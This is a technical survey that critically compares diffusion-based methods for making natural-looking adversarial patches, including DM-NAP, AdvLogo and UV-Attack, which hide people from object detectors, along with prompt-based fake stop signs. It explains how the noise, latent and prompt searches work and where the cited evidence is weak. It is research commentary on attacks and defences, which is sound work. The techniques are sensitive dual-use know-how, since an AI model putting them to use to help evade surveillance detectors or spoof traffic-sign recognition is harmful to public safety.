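The constant hardly matters. Chen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues use a sign-based update, which moves every entry of the latent up or down by the same amount. A positive constant doesn't change this update, because $1.83\,g$ has the same signs as $g$. Wang and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Multiplying every gradient by 1.83 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 1.83, so the step stays the same, apart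 from the effect of a tiny number in the denominator that prevents division by zero. In plain gradient descent, the constant would act as part of the step size. With a sign-based update or Adam, the attacker can therefore leave the constant out and apply to the starting latent whatever change would have helped at the final one.

Leaving out the network's derivative discards all information about how denoising transforms a change to the starting latent. Suppose natural images vary along one direction in latent space like a standard normal variable, and don't vary at all along another. With a perfect noise predictor and the three steps above, moving the starting latent by one unit along the first direction moves the final latent by about 0.85. Moving it along the second doesn't move the final latent, because denoising removes the change completely. The skipped gradient gives both directions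 the same factor, 1.83. A sign-based optimiser will therefore take full-sized steps along some directions even though the diffusion model then erases those changes.

A real noise predictor also links different parts of the picture, so changing the noise in one corner may turn a dog's head in the middle. The skipped gradient omits these links, as if each entry of the starting latent affected only the same entry of the final one. The lost information is mostly about layout and content, even though the ability to search over content was the reason for using a diffusion model.

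It is harder to tell how much skipping the exact gradient weakens an attack in practice. Jiang and colleagues ran their attack with both kinds of gradient, and the exact one, computed with checkpointing, fooled unseen classifiers about 12 percentage points more often on average. But the exact version used 10 denoising steps and the skipped version used 50, so the difference does not come from the gradient alone. They also found that the exact version got worse with more than ten steps, which they attributed to the length of the gradient chain. The skipped version still did about 12 points better than Chen and colleagues' original attack, which also skips the exact gradient, so changing other parts of the method can improve an attack considerably even with a crude gradient.

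## Redrawing a generated patch again and again

Lin and colleagues posted their method in July 2023, and Yan and colleagues, who call it DM-NAP, cite a 2025 version from the IEEE International Conference on Image Processing. Lin and colleagues believe they were the first to make naturalistic patches for object detectors with a diffusion model. The claim holds only for detectors, because in May 2023 Xue, Araujo and colleagues had used a diffusion model to make printed patches against image classifiers, in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*. One of their patches, which began as a picture of a green apple, made a classifier misidentify a computer mouse, and another, which began as a picture of a cat, got a backpack classified as a Yorkshire terrier.

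Both methods rely on an image-editing technique that Meng, He and colleagues (2021) introduced in *SDEdit*. The user paints a crude picture in a few coloured strokes. The program adds enough noise to hide the unnatural detail but not the layout. A diffusion model then removes the noise, which leaves a realistic picture with roughly the same layout. In DM-NAP the patch replaces the painting, and the program redraws it at every iteration of the training loop.

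### One iteration

Before the loop starts, Stable Diffusion generates a picture from pure noise and a prompt, such as "A high quality photo of a Pomeranian, clean background". A negative prompt lists faults to avoid, including "bad anatomy" and "weird eyes". Diffusion programs usually replace the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with the negative prompt, so each denoising step moves the image away from those faults.

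The program stores the patch as a latent $z$. Each iteration begins by adding fresh noise $\epsilon$ to it, up to level 500 of 1000:

$$z_{500} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{500}}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{500}}\,\epsilon \approx 0.53\,z + 0.85\,\epsilon$$

The two weights come from Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule. It adds noise more slowly than the schedule of Ho and colleagues, which would give the picture a weight of only 0.28 at this point. The noisy latent therefore still contains much of the patch.

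Lin and colleagues wanted three denoising steps, so they divided 500 by three and rounded down to a step size of 166. The noise predictor runs at levels 500, 334 and 168. From 168 the sampler goes straight to the clean latent, because another step of 166 would leave it at level 2 and it would need a fourth call to the predictor to remove the little noise left.

| Noise level | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise |
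|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 334 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 168 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each step is an ordinary DDIM step. At level 500 the network predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon$ under the same prompt that produced the first picture, and the sampler estimates the clean latent and mixes it with less of the same noise:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_{500} - 0.85\,\hat\epsilon}{0.53}, \qquad z_{334} = 0.73\,\hat z_0 + 0.68\,\hat\epsilon$$

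After the third step, the decoder turns the result into a picture $P'$. The program pastes $P'$ onto the people in a batch of photographs, with random changes to brightness and contrast and some added noise, and runs the detector. The objective is the usual one, except that the detector sees the redrawn patch $P'$ and not the stored patch $P$:

$$\min_{P}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{det}}(I_i, P') + 0.1\,L_{\text{tv}}(P'), \qquad P' = \text{redraw}(P, 500, c)$$

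The gradient travels back through the detector, the decoder, the three denoising steps and the noising formula to the stored latent. Adam then changes that latent slightly, with a learning rate of 0.005, and the next iteration adds new noise to it. Memory was sufficient for batches of eight photographs with most detectors, but for only one photograph at a time with YOLOv4.

So the stored patch differs from the pasted one, and the loss depends only on the pasted one. The same is true in Xue and colleagues' method. They print the redrawn patch and report that the stored one is noisier.

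### A generated picture and fresh noise

Lin and colleagues started from a generated picture of a dog rather than a photograph because the generated one fits the diffusion model's interpretation of the prompt, whereas the model may represent an arbitrary photograph poorly. This is sensible because every iteration redraws the patch under the prompt. If the model would never have produced the starting picture from that prompt, the redrawing would start changing it at once, before the detector's output had influenced the patch.

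They do not test this choice, and it depends on how much noise the method adds. Xue and colleagues start from pictures the user chooses and add noise to only 10% to 30% of the full level, which preserves more of the original. Their diffusion model also takes no prompt, so the picture cannot conflict with one.

In DM-NAP, fresh noise makes the same stored patch come out slightly different each time, whereas a GAN patch goes onto the photographs exactly as the generator made it. Lin and colleagues argue that this variation gives the optimiser more ways to strengthen the attack while the patch stays natural. The variation also works much like expectation over transformation. Later iterations will not reinforce a change that helps under only one draw of noise, so the changes that accumulate should be those that still help when the noise changes.

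An experiment by Xue and colleagues on whole images supports the idea that such changes exist. They put a purifier in front of several classifiers. To get rid of any attack, the purifier adds noise to each image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Conventional perturbations, made by following the classifier's gradient within a limit on each pixel's change, fooled ResNet-50 35% of the time. Images optimised through the redrawing step fooled it 72% of the time, and the stored versions of those images 88%. The gain was smaller on four other classifiers. On ResNet-101, for example, the success rate rose from 18% to 36% for the redrawn images and 38% for the stored ones.

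This is evidence for optimising through the redrawing step, but it doesn't show whether the noise has to be new each time. Lin and colleagues support their claim with an ablation that varies the amount of noise. To test whether new noise matters, they would have had to compare it with a run that reuses the same noise throughout.

In the supplement to the later, 2025 version, Lin and colleagues outline a loop that stores the half-noised latent, denoises it without randomness and updates it directly. The outline includes no step that adds new noise between updates. As outlined, DM-NAP is similar to the method of Miao and colleagues, who draw the starting noise once and then adjust it, except that DM-NAP starts from a half-noised picture.

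### How much noise to add

When the starting level was below about 0.3 of the maximum, Lin and colleagues got images resembling those of the GAN patch, which is made by adjusting a generator's latent directly. This is to be expected, because redrawing hardly changes a picture with little added noise. Above about 0.7, the gradient vanished and training took longer. They recommend a level between 0.4 and 0.6.

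Meng and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in image editing. Adding more noise made their results more realistic but less faithful to what the user had painted, and levels of 0.3 to 0.6 worked well. Those levels are only roughly comparable to the ones used for patches, because their diffusion models had different noise schedules. In a patch, the changes made to fool the detector correspond to the user's brushstrokes, which stay crude if too little noise is added and disappear if too much is added.

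The reason the gradient should vanish is less obvious. Adding noise up to level 500 multiplies the gradient by 0.53, but the part of the denoising steps that doesn't involve the network multiplies it by 1/0.53, and the same cancellation happens at any level. Xue and colleagues also have a variant of their attack that treats the derivative of the whole redrawing step as a constant. In attacks on whole images, this variant needed half the time and a quarter of the memory, and it still had a high success rate.

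So the gradient must shrink in the noise predictor. Suppose natural latents vary along some direction like a standard normal variable. When the patch is redrawn from level 500, at most 53% of a small change to the stored latent along that direction carries over to the redrawn latent, even with a perfect predictor. The share is at most 29% from level 700 and about 7% from level 1000. The rest of the picture comes from the prompt and the fresh noise.

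Small gradients alone need not keep Adam from making progress, because it rescales them. A more likely problem is that at high noise levels, most of what the picture shows depends on the noise. Successive iterations then produce quite different dogs, and a change that would improve one may not improve the next.

To compare settings, Lin and colleagues measured how similar the finished patch was to the first picture using CLIP, a model that gives images with similar content similar vectors. Picture quality was worse at low noise levels. At high levels the pictures looked good, but the attack did not influence them and they lost their original subject. CLIP similarity measures only how much of the content survived, so the recommended range is based more on how the patches looked and how the training behaved than on detection scores.

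They found that varying the step size in the same experiment made little visible difference. They justify using three steps by noting that smaller steps improve a picture only up to a point, while each additional step takes more time and memory. They also tried guidance weights from 1 to 20 to see whether following the prompt more closely would make the patches look more natural, but they do not name a best value.

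### What the prompt contributes

In another ablation, Lin and colleagues generated the first picture from a prompt as usual but then redrew it without one. YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast version of YOLOv4, had an mAP of 8.21% with the resulting patch and 8.45% with the dog patch made with the prompt throughout. The attack was about equally strong, but the patch redrawn without a prompt no longer looked natural.

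Both runs began with a natural picture, which a diffusion model trained on natural images redrew at every iteration. With these settings, that was not enough to keep the patch looking natural, and the prompt made much of the difference. When the prompt is used, every redrawing pulls the patch back towards a photograph of a dog, however the detector's gradient has distorted it. Without a prompt, the result can be any plausible picture, so redrawing with half the noise and three steps may leave many of the distortions in place.

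Removing the prompt may also have removed the effect of classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without a prompt. The patch may have lost its natural look because it lost the subject "dog", this exaggeration, or both. A run with the prompt but without the exaggeration would help to tell these causes apart.

The results of Xue and colleagues also suggest that natural patches don't always need a prompt. Their diffusion model uses none, yet their printed patches look smoother and more realistic than those of two earlier methods. However, they show only two cases of printed patches, and their method starts from a chosen picture and adds less noise. The prompt may matter most when the program adds so much noise that the old picture can no longer determine the new one.

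The nearly equal scores are harder to interpret. A difference of 0.24 percentage points between two single patches could easily be chance, and changing the subject made a larger difference, with a car patch scoring 7.75% on the same detector. A stronger attack was possible, since the noise-like patch of Thys and colleagues brought YOLOv4-tiny down to 3.25% even though they had optimised it against YOLOv2. If the prompt had been the main limit on DM-NAP, removing it should have brought the score closer to 3.25%. The main limit may instead be the redrawing itself, which would erase much of the fine pattern that a noise-like patch can use.

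One subject and one detector can't settle this, however. Yan and colleagues, who hold that a fixed prompt does weaken an attack, tested four prompts against YOLOv3, keeping each fixed while they optimised only the starting latent:

| Subject of the prompt | AP |
|---|---|
| A dog | 24% |
| An astronaut riding a horse | 25% |
| A cat on a windowsill | 54% |
| A sunflower field | 60% |

Their method differs from DM-NAP, and these too are single patches, but a spread of 36 points is hard to explain by chance alone. A dog is one of the subjects that work well. Keeping the prompt may hardly weaken a patch showing a dog but greatly weaken one showing a field of sunflowers, and the ablation by Lin and colleagues would not reveal this difference.

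## Searching the starting noise

Lin and colleagues add new noise to their patch at every iteration. A simpler method keeps the prompt fixed, draws the starting noise once, and updates that noise using the detector's gradient, much as Hu and colleagues adjust the GAN's input vector.

The starting noise affects the picture so strongly because of how diffusion models are trained. With Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the training picture still has a weight of about 0.07 at the highest noise level. Natural pictures have most of their power at low spatial frequencies (broad areas of light and dark), while the noise has equal power at all frequencies. Mostly the picture's broad layout therefore remains visible under that much noise, and the network learns to use it. Pure noise contains no picture, but the network treats a region where the values happen to be high as the remains of one, and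 the later denoising steps build on that.

Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found evidence for this. Current text-to-image models often produce nearly identical pictures from one prompt, whatever the random noise, so the researchers optimised the starting noise of two models to make four pictures from the same prompt as different as possible. Most of the change to the noise was in the lowest third of its frequencies. The lack of variety in current models weakens the claim by Rombach and colleagues that diffusion models do not suffer from mode collapse, though the two models tested are fast, distilled ones and not the versions of Stable Diffusion used for patches. It also gives a patch maker a reason to optimise the noise rather than try many random draws, which may all produce similar pictures.

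### Why the noise has to look random

The values in proper starting noise follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They are also independent of each other, so they form no pattern and the noise is "white", with the same expected power at every frequency. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) showed that both properties matter. Given the prompt "A car", the image generator FLUX made a clean picture when the noise had both properties and a visibly worse one when either was missing.

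A checkerboard of $+1$ and $-1$ has the right mean and standard deviation for starting noise but is nothing like noise. When Hwang and colleagues started from a checkerboard latent and optimised it with penalties that depend on the values but not their arrangement, strong traces of the checkerboard remained after 10,000 iterations.

An attack tends to push the noise away from this distribution, because optimisation doesn't keep the noise random unless the loss requires it. *InpaintSLat* (2026), a method for editing 3D objects, optimises the starting noise so that part of an object stays the same while the prompt determines the rest. The preserved part came out well, but the new part became more distorted the longer the optimisation ran. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) describes a similar effect when the only goal was a brighter or darker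 picture. At equal brightness, animals generated without a penalty on improbable noise were more likely to have the wrong colour for their prompt.

Departing from Gaussian noise doesn't always make the pictures worse, though. *Not All Noises Are Created Equally* (2024) reports that optimised noise that was only approximately Gaussian gave better pictures than true Gaussian noise. Harrington and colleagues got more varied pictures, with little loss of quality, by slightly raising the starting noise's power at low frequencies, but quality fell when they raised it further. So the noise seems to need to stay close to Gaussian, and how close probably depends on the kind of pattern the optimisation adds.

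### A mean and a spread for the noise

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the Latent Diffusion Patch in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*. (They are not the Chen and colleagues whose gradient shortcut Wang and colleagues use.) They trained a diffusion model on about 5,000 photographs of cats, which an autoencoder compressed into latents of 64 by 64 by 20 numbers. The model takes no prompt, so its training photographs determine what the patch shows, and a different subject would need a new model.

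Instead of optimising the starting noise $z_T$ itself, they optimise the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the distribution it comes from:

$$z_T = \mu + \sigma\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The optimisation starts from a standard Gaussian. A penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from it:

$$L_{\text{kl}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \log\sigma^2 - 1\right)$$

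It equals zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ and grows in every direction from there. (The formula as printed has $\mu$ in place of $\mu^2$, which would reward an ever more negative mean, so this is probably a misprint.) The full loss adds total variation and a term for colours that a printer cannot reproduce:

$$L = L_{\text{det}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{kl}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{tv}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{nps}}$$

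*InitNO* (2024) also trains the mean and spread of the starting noise with a KL penalty, but for ordinary image generation. There too, optimising too much had led to pictures unlike those the model normally makes.

Chen and colleagues do not say whether $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are two numbers for the whole latent or a separate pair for each of its 81,920 entries, and how well the penalty works depends on which it is. Two numbers would leave almost nothing to search over, because they could strengthen, weaken or shift all of the noise at once but could not move a cat's ear in the image. If the program instead computed a single mean and spread from a freely optimised latent, the penalty would miss patterns such as the checkerboard, for which it is zero. A separate pair for each entry seems the most likely reading. It allows a full search and also penalises patterns in the means, since a checkerboard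 of means at $\pm1$ adds 0.5 per entry.

The effect of the 0.5 weight is therefore unclear without knowing whether the program averages or sums the penalty over the latent's entries. If the attack shifts every mean by 0.1, the penalty per entry is 0.005. Averaged over the latent and multiplied by 0.5, it adds 0.0025 to the loss, which is tiny next to a detection loss that can reach 1. If the penalty is summed instead, it adds about 205, and the detector would have practically no influence on the result.

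The small learning rate may also help keep the noise close to Gaussian. Chen and colleagues use Adam with a rate of 0.0001, so each update typically moves a mean by no more than about that much. With 12 photographs in a batch, one pass through the INRIA training set is about 50 updates, so shifting a mean by 0.1 takes around 20 passes even if every update goes in the same direction. In a short run, the noise would therefore stay close to Gaussian even without the penalty. They do not compare runs with and without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

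The patches lowered the mAP of the detector they were made for to between 12% (YOLOv2) and 32% (YOLOv3), and a patch made for YOLOv2 lowered that of four other YOLO models to between 24% and 57%. These figures are not entirely reliable, since two tables in the paper give different white-box mAPs for YOLOv4 (19% and 26%). In tests with printed patches, the detector also labelled the patch a cat. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the patch looks natural, and it does suggest that the optimisation had not destroyed the features detectors use to recognise cats.

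### Moving the noise in the frequency domain

Miao and colleagues' AdvLogo uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "a dog, 8k". It sets a hard limit on how far the noise can move, instead of a penalty that a large enough gain against the detector could outweigh.

Miao and colleagues draw a latent of ordinary Gaussian noise and apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites it as a sum of waves. Each wave has a coefficient with a real and an imaginary part. Their loss is the average squared confidence of the detector's boxes. Squaring gives confident detections more weight, while the usual loss includes only the most confident one. They then move every real and imaginary part by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the loss, using a gradient approximated to save memory. If a part has moved more than 30 from its original value, they set it back to that limit. An inverse transform turns the coefficients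 back into a latent, and the loop repeats, with five updates per batch and 20 passes through the photographs.

A bound of 30 sounds enormous for noise whose values rarely exceed 4, but Fourier coefficients are on a different scale. The latent has 4 by 64 by 64 entries, or $D = 16{,}384$. A coefficient adds up all of them, each multiplied by a cosine (for the real part) or a sine (for the imaginary part), and since squared cosines and squared sines average one half, nearly every part has variance $D/2$:

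$$\text{spread of each part} = \sqrt{16{,}384/2} \approx 90.5$$

So the search can move each part by about a third of its normal spread. Parseval's theorem, which relates the total power of a signal to that of its coefficients, converts this into a change in the latent:

$$\sum_n |\Delta z_n|^2 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_k |\Delta \tilde z_k|^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{D}\cdot D\,(30^2 + 30^2) = 1800$$

Dividing by the 16,384 entries gives a mean squared change of 0.11, so the root-mean-square change is at most 0.33, or about a third of the noise's standard deviation. The search can probably get near this limit. Reaching 30 takes 150 steps of 0.2 in the same direction, and 20 passes with five updates per batch allow 200 steps if the photographs fill just two batches.

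Noise altered this much is no longer strictly Gaussian. If the change is unrelated to the original noise, the latent vector becomes about 5% longer, while random draws of this size vary in length by only about 0.6%. Miao and colleagues write that a diffusion model needs strictly Gaussian noise, but their own good-looking patches suggest that it still works when the noise departs moderately from Gaussian.

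### The frequency domain or the size of the bound?

Miao and colleagues argue that the frequency domain itself preserves the picture, because each coefficient contains information from every point of the latent, so changing one disturbs the distribution less than changing a point directly. In their examples, patches optimised directly in the latent look degraded, while those optimised through the Fourier transform still show a clear dog.

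The two domains differ here only because the method takes the sign of each gradient and clips each number separately, and these operations give different results on coefficients and on latent entries. The transform alone can't explain the difference, because it is linear and preserves lengths up to a constant factor. Plain gradient descent with matched step sizes would therefore produce the same sequence of latents in either domain.

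A better argument for the frequency domain is that clipping coefficients prevents the search from putting all of its allowed change into one broad pattern. The denoising network responds most strongly to broad patterns. Under AdvLogo's bound, the coefficient for the latent's overall average can move by only 30, which shifts the average by 0.002. If an attacker instead clipped the latent directly, with the same root-mean-square change allowed, each entry could move by up to 0.33. The search could then raise every entry by 0.33, which would move that coefficient by about 5,400, some 42 times its normal spread of 128.

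The same bound allows very large local changes. If every real part rose by 30, the waves would cancel everywhere except at a single entry of the latent, which would rise by 30. A direct limit of 0.33 would prevent this. Which kind of clipping is safer depends on which of these distortions attacks tend to produce in practice, which is unclear from the published examples.

Miao and colleagues also give no step size or bound for the version that works directly on the latent. If they kept the same numbers, each update would have moved every latent entry by 0.2, about 90 times the root-mean-square movement of 0.0022 through the Fourier transform, and a limit of 30 on each entry would hardly have restricted the changes. The pictures could then have degraded because the changes were too large, regardless of the domain in which they were made. Running both versions with the same root-mean-square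 change would separate the two explanations, but until someone does, the size of the bound is at least as good an explanation as the domain.

### Adjusting the unconditional embedding too

AdvLogo also changes the unconditional embedding, which represents the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. At a guidance scale of 7.5, for example, any change in the prediction made with this embedding is multiplied by $-6.5$ in the combined prediction, so even a small adjustment can have a visible effect. To save computation, Miao and colleagues adjust the embedding only for the first of their 20 denoising steps. They set no limit on how far it can move, but use a small step size of 0.0001.

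They tested the parts of the method separately on patches made against YOLOv2. The scores are mAP:

| What the search changes | YOLOv2 | Average of six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.52% | 73.92% |
| Unconditional embedding only | 61.40% | 71.70% |
| Latent only | 39.82% | 55.42% |
| Both | 37.60% | 44.13% |

An ordinary generated image of a dog is about as effective as Hu and colleagues' grey square, so nearly all of the attack's effect comes from the optimisation. Changing the embedding alone lowers the average on the other detectors by only 2 points, while changing the latent alone lowers it by 18.5. Changing both lowers it by almost 30, about 9 more than the sum of the separate effects.

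Oddly, the embedding helps much more against detectors that the attack never used. Adding it to the latent search lowers the score of YOLOv2, which the attack did use, by 2 points and the average score of the other detectors by 11. Miao and colleagues observe that patches made with and without the embedding look quite different, and conclude that it determines which region of possible pictures the denoising reaches. One such region may contain patches that transfer better. But the table appears to compare a single patch per row, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Changing "8k" to "portrait" in the prompt, which should not matter much to a detector, moved the same average by 5 points. Several runs from different starting noise would show whether the embedding reliably helps.

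### Does every subject have an adversarial version?

AdvLogo is based on the hypothesis that every semantic category, such as "dog", contains a region of pictures that people still recognise as belonging to it but that make a detector fail.

The most basic claim is that, for at least one category, some pictures fool a model while still looking to people like that category. This is almost certainly true if any such picture counts, because an invisible perturbation can fool many models while leaving a photograph of a dog looking the same. The claim is interesting only if the picture must also look natural and work as a patch, hiding the person it covers from a detector in many different scenes. AdvLogo's dogs are decent evidence for this stronger claim, though Miao and colleagues judged their appearance using examples and a model that predicts aesthetic scores, and did not ask people whether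 they saw a dog.

The hypothesis also requires a way to get from an ordinary dog to an adversarial one. Miao and colleagues argue that two very different dogs become nearly indistinguishable under heavy noise, so a small change there can lead from one to the other. The arithmetic supports this. Stable Diffusion scales its latents to a standard deviation of about 1, so two unrelated pictures differ by about 1.4 per entry. At the highest noise level, a picture has a weight of only 0.07, so the two differ by about 0.1 when the same noise is added to both. AdvLogo's bound allows a change three times as large. The bound is therefore large enough, but changing the noise by the right amount doesn't guarantee that denoising will produce the intended dog, because countless combinations of picture and noise give the same noisy latent.

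The result must also still look like a dog. Miao and colleagues try to ensure this by leaving the text embedding unchanged. The prompt does help, as Lin and colleagues found when they removed it. But a fixed prompt didn't prevent the wrongly coloured animals in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, so keeping the dog recognisable also depends on constraining the noise.

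The boldest part is the word "every". To test it, Miao and colleagues tried a second noun and a second ending for the prompt, again attacking YOLOv2:

| Prompt | YOLOv2 | Average of six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| a dog, 8k | 37.60% | 44.13% |
| a dog, portrait | 34.54% | 48.99% |
| a tree, 8k | 31.21% | 54.00% |
| a tree, portrait | 40.50% | 52.49% |

Patches of trees are also effective, so dogs are not the only subject that works. But two subjects are little evidence for a claim about all categories, because thousands remain untested. There is also no score for an unoptimised tree, so it is uncertain how much of the effect comes from the optimisation.

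Miao and colleagues also suggest that some categories may suit attacks better than others, since the dog patches transfer better than the tree patches. The gap is 10 points with one ending and 3.5 with the other, and the strongest of the four patches against YOLOv2 itself is a tree, so this is weak evidence for a difference between dogs and trees. Yan and colleagues found a much larger spread among four prompts, which is better evidence that the subject matters. If it does, it makes sense to search for a good subject too, as Yan and colleagues do alongside a limited search of the noise.

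The weakest subject, a sunflower field, did hardly better than a grey square. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on how badly a detector must fail, which the hypothesis does not define. If the patch has to hide most people from the detector, the result is evidence against the hypothesis, at least for that method. The hypothesis is probably true, but not very informative, if any drop in detection beyond an ordinary picture's effect is enough.

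Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test on a different kind of target in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*. They attacked two programs that distinguish AI-generated pictures from real ones. They used 1,000 prompts of the form "photo of a [label]", one for each category in the ImageNet dataset, and optimised only the starting noise. For every prompt they found six pictures that passed as real, many of them within about ten steps. This supports the idea that a search of the noise can find weaknesses under almost any prompt. But the task is far easier than hiding a person, because each picture was the classifier's whole input and had to fool one classifier only once. Zhou and colleagues also collected successes from different starting noises until they had six per prompt, so their result shows that such pictures exist but doesn't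 measure how often a search succeeds.

### Searching without guidance, or after denoising

*UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) makes patches for clothing and drops the requirement that they stay close to ordinary pictures. It repeats a generated patch across the clothes of a 3D model of a person, rendered in many poses and from many angles. The search of the starting noise begins with particle swarm optimisation, which moves 50 candidate noises towards the best ones found so far without using gradients. Adam then refines the best candidate. The method sets no bound on the noise and switches off classifier-free guidance, so the noise predictor still receives the prompt but its effect is not amplified.

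Guidance made the patches look more natural but weakened the attack, both on the detector used for optimisation and on other detectors. Li and colleagues explain that guidance keeps images in the regions to which the diffusion model assigns the highest probability, which leaves fewer patches to choose from.

UV-Attack's patches hid people from the detector Fast R-CNN in 93% of images with poses not used in training. Most of this success comes from training on varied poses and covering more of the body, rather than from searching the starting noise. A similar diffusion search trained on one fixed pose succeeded only 26% of the time. In a separate test, patterning only the upper body gave a success rate of 23%, while adding the arms and thighs raised it to 84%. UV-Attack therefore can't show how well a single patch on a shirt would work without guidance.

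Li and colleagues tested a far wider range of subjects than dogs and trees. They used all 79 labels in the COCO object dataset other than "person" as prompts, and reported the average success rate against person detectors. Some labels may have failed, which an average would not show, and without guidance it is less certain that each pattern still looks like the object in its prompt.

A change to the latent can also come after denoising. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, attack systems that recognise the same person or face across different cameras. They train a separate network to produce a change $\delta$, which they add to the finished latent $l$ before decoding it:

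$$\bar l = l + \delta$$

Once trained, the network makes a patch in a single pass, with no new optimisation for each person. The starting noise stays Gaussian, but no later denoising step can correct an unnatural change. The patch therefore stays natural only if $\delta$ stays small, so Claudel and colleagues add a penalty on the size of $\delta$.

On pedestrian images, the naturalistic patch lowered the mAP of the model it was trained against from 90% to 5%, but that of a model not used in training only from 72% to 43%. A patch that did not have to look natural lowered both to 0.4%, so the requirement weakened the attack mainly on the model not used in training.

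## Searching the words of the prompt

The methods above keep the user's prompt fixed and change the noise, the latent or the unconditional embedding. Other attacks change the prompt itself. The simplest of these give an ordinary image generator an oddly worded request, without any optimisation.

### Stop signs without the features of a stop sign

Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, asked text-to-image programs for familiar objects without the features people use to recognise them. They call this the natural denoising diffusion attack, and their collection of images the NDDA dataset. For a stop sign, the prompts change the shape, colour, text and pattern, separately or together, as in "square stop sign", "blue stop sign", or a stop sign with "hello" on it. For each of the 16 combinations, they generated 50 images with each of three diffusion models,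 then ran five detectors on the images. They counted an image as fooling a detector if the detector reported at least one stop sign with a confidence of 0.5 or more.

The attack aims to make a detector find something that isn't there, so a high detection rate means a strong attack. Patches against person detectors instead aim to prevent detection.

The difference also helps explain why a prompt can be enough. The attacker wants the detector to report a stop sign and can put "stop sign" in the prompt. There is no equivalent word for hiding a person from the detector, and Miao and colleagues' unoptimised picture of a dog hardly did so.

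These are the detection rates for the stop signs, averaged over the five detectors:

| What the prompt changes | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 74% | 98% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Changing one feature usually leaves most of the images detectable, but changing all four leaves at most a third detectable. Results also vary widely between detectors. With all four features changed, YOLOv5 found a stop sign in 6% of Stable Diffusion's images, while DETR, which has a different architecture, found one in 48%. YOLOv5 found none in the images from the other two models.

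Which feature matters depends on the object. In the supplement, Sato and colleagues report that changing a fire hydrant's shape reduced detection from 82% to 12% with Stable Diffusion 2. Changing a horse's shape raised it from 84% to 98%.

### Do people still recognise the object?

If a "blue stop sign" still looks like a stop sign to everybody, a detector that identifies it as one has made no serious mistake. Sato and colleagues therefore showed images to 82 people and asked whether the object was there. Only 7% saw a stop sign in DeepFloyd's images with altered text, although detectors found one in 88% of such images. Similarly, only 7% of people recognised DeepFloyd's horses with an altered shape as horses, while detectors did so in 90% of tests.

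These figures are a little less striking than they look. Only 65% of participants said that photographs of real stop signs contained a stop sign, so many must have interpreted the question more strictly than the researchers intended. The study also used three images per prompt, chosen from those that had fooled at least one detector, while the 88% comes from all 50.

In a later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a very different result. They report that 68% of their participants took images made by Sato and colleagues' method for real traffic signs. Across eight detectors, generated stop signs that contained the word "STOP" succeeded 45.8% of the time, and those without it 15.3%. So a good part of the attack's apparent success may come from diffusion models that ignore the prompt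 and draw something close to a real stop sign.

Their own method, DiffSign, restyles a whole sign, producing a 60 cm poster (for example, one with a ghost painted on it) that a detector classifies as a stop sign. Because DiffSign does not add a patch to an existing object, its success rates are not comparable with those of patches worn by people.

### Why the detectors respond

Sato and colleagues attribute the effect to non-robust features, patterns that help a model predict the right label but mean nothing to people. If a diffusion model learns these patterns along with the visible ones, it may keep drawing them even when the prompt removes the red octagon.

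To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs processed to remove non-robust features. Both recognised 93% of the stop signs made with plain prompts. When the prompt changed all four visible features, the first classifier still labelled 78% of the images as stop signs and the second 61%. The second classifier's larger drop supports their explanation, but 61% is still high for a classifier that should have learned not to rely on the hidden patterns. Perhaps many of the images kept visible traces of a stop sign, or the processing did not remove all the non-robust features. For fire hydrants, the second classifier lost much more accuracy than the first on DeepFloyd's images, but about the same amount on images from the other two models.

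They also tested whether detectors and generators respond to the same quirks because they share training data. On three small image datasets, it made little difference whether a classifier and a diffusion model had trained on the same half of the data. This is some evidence against that explanation, though large text-to-image models may behave differently from small ones trained on handwritten digits.

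Sato and colleagues conclude that the attack is much stronger with diffusion models than with GANs, because detectors rarely found stop signs in the images from BigSleep, which steers BigGAN with text. But people saw a stop sign in only 4% of BigSleep's images even when the prompt was plain. BigSleep is bad at drawing stop signs, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether a GAN that could draw them would produce the same hidden patterns.

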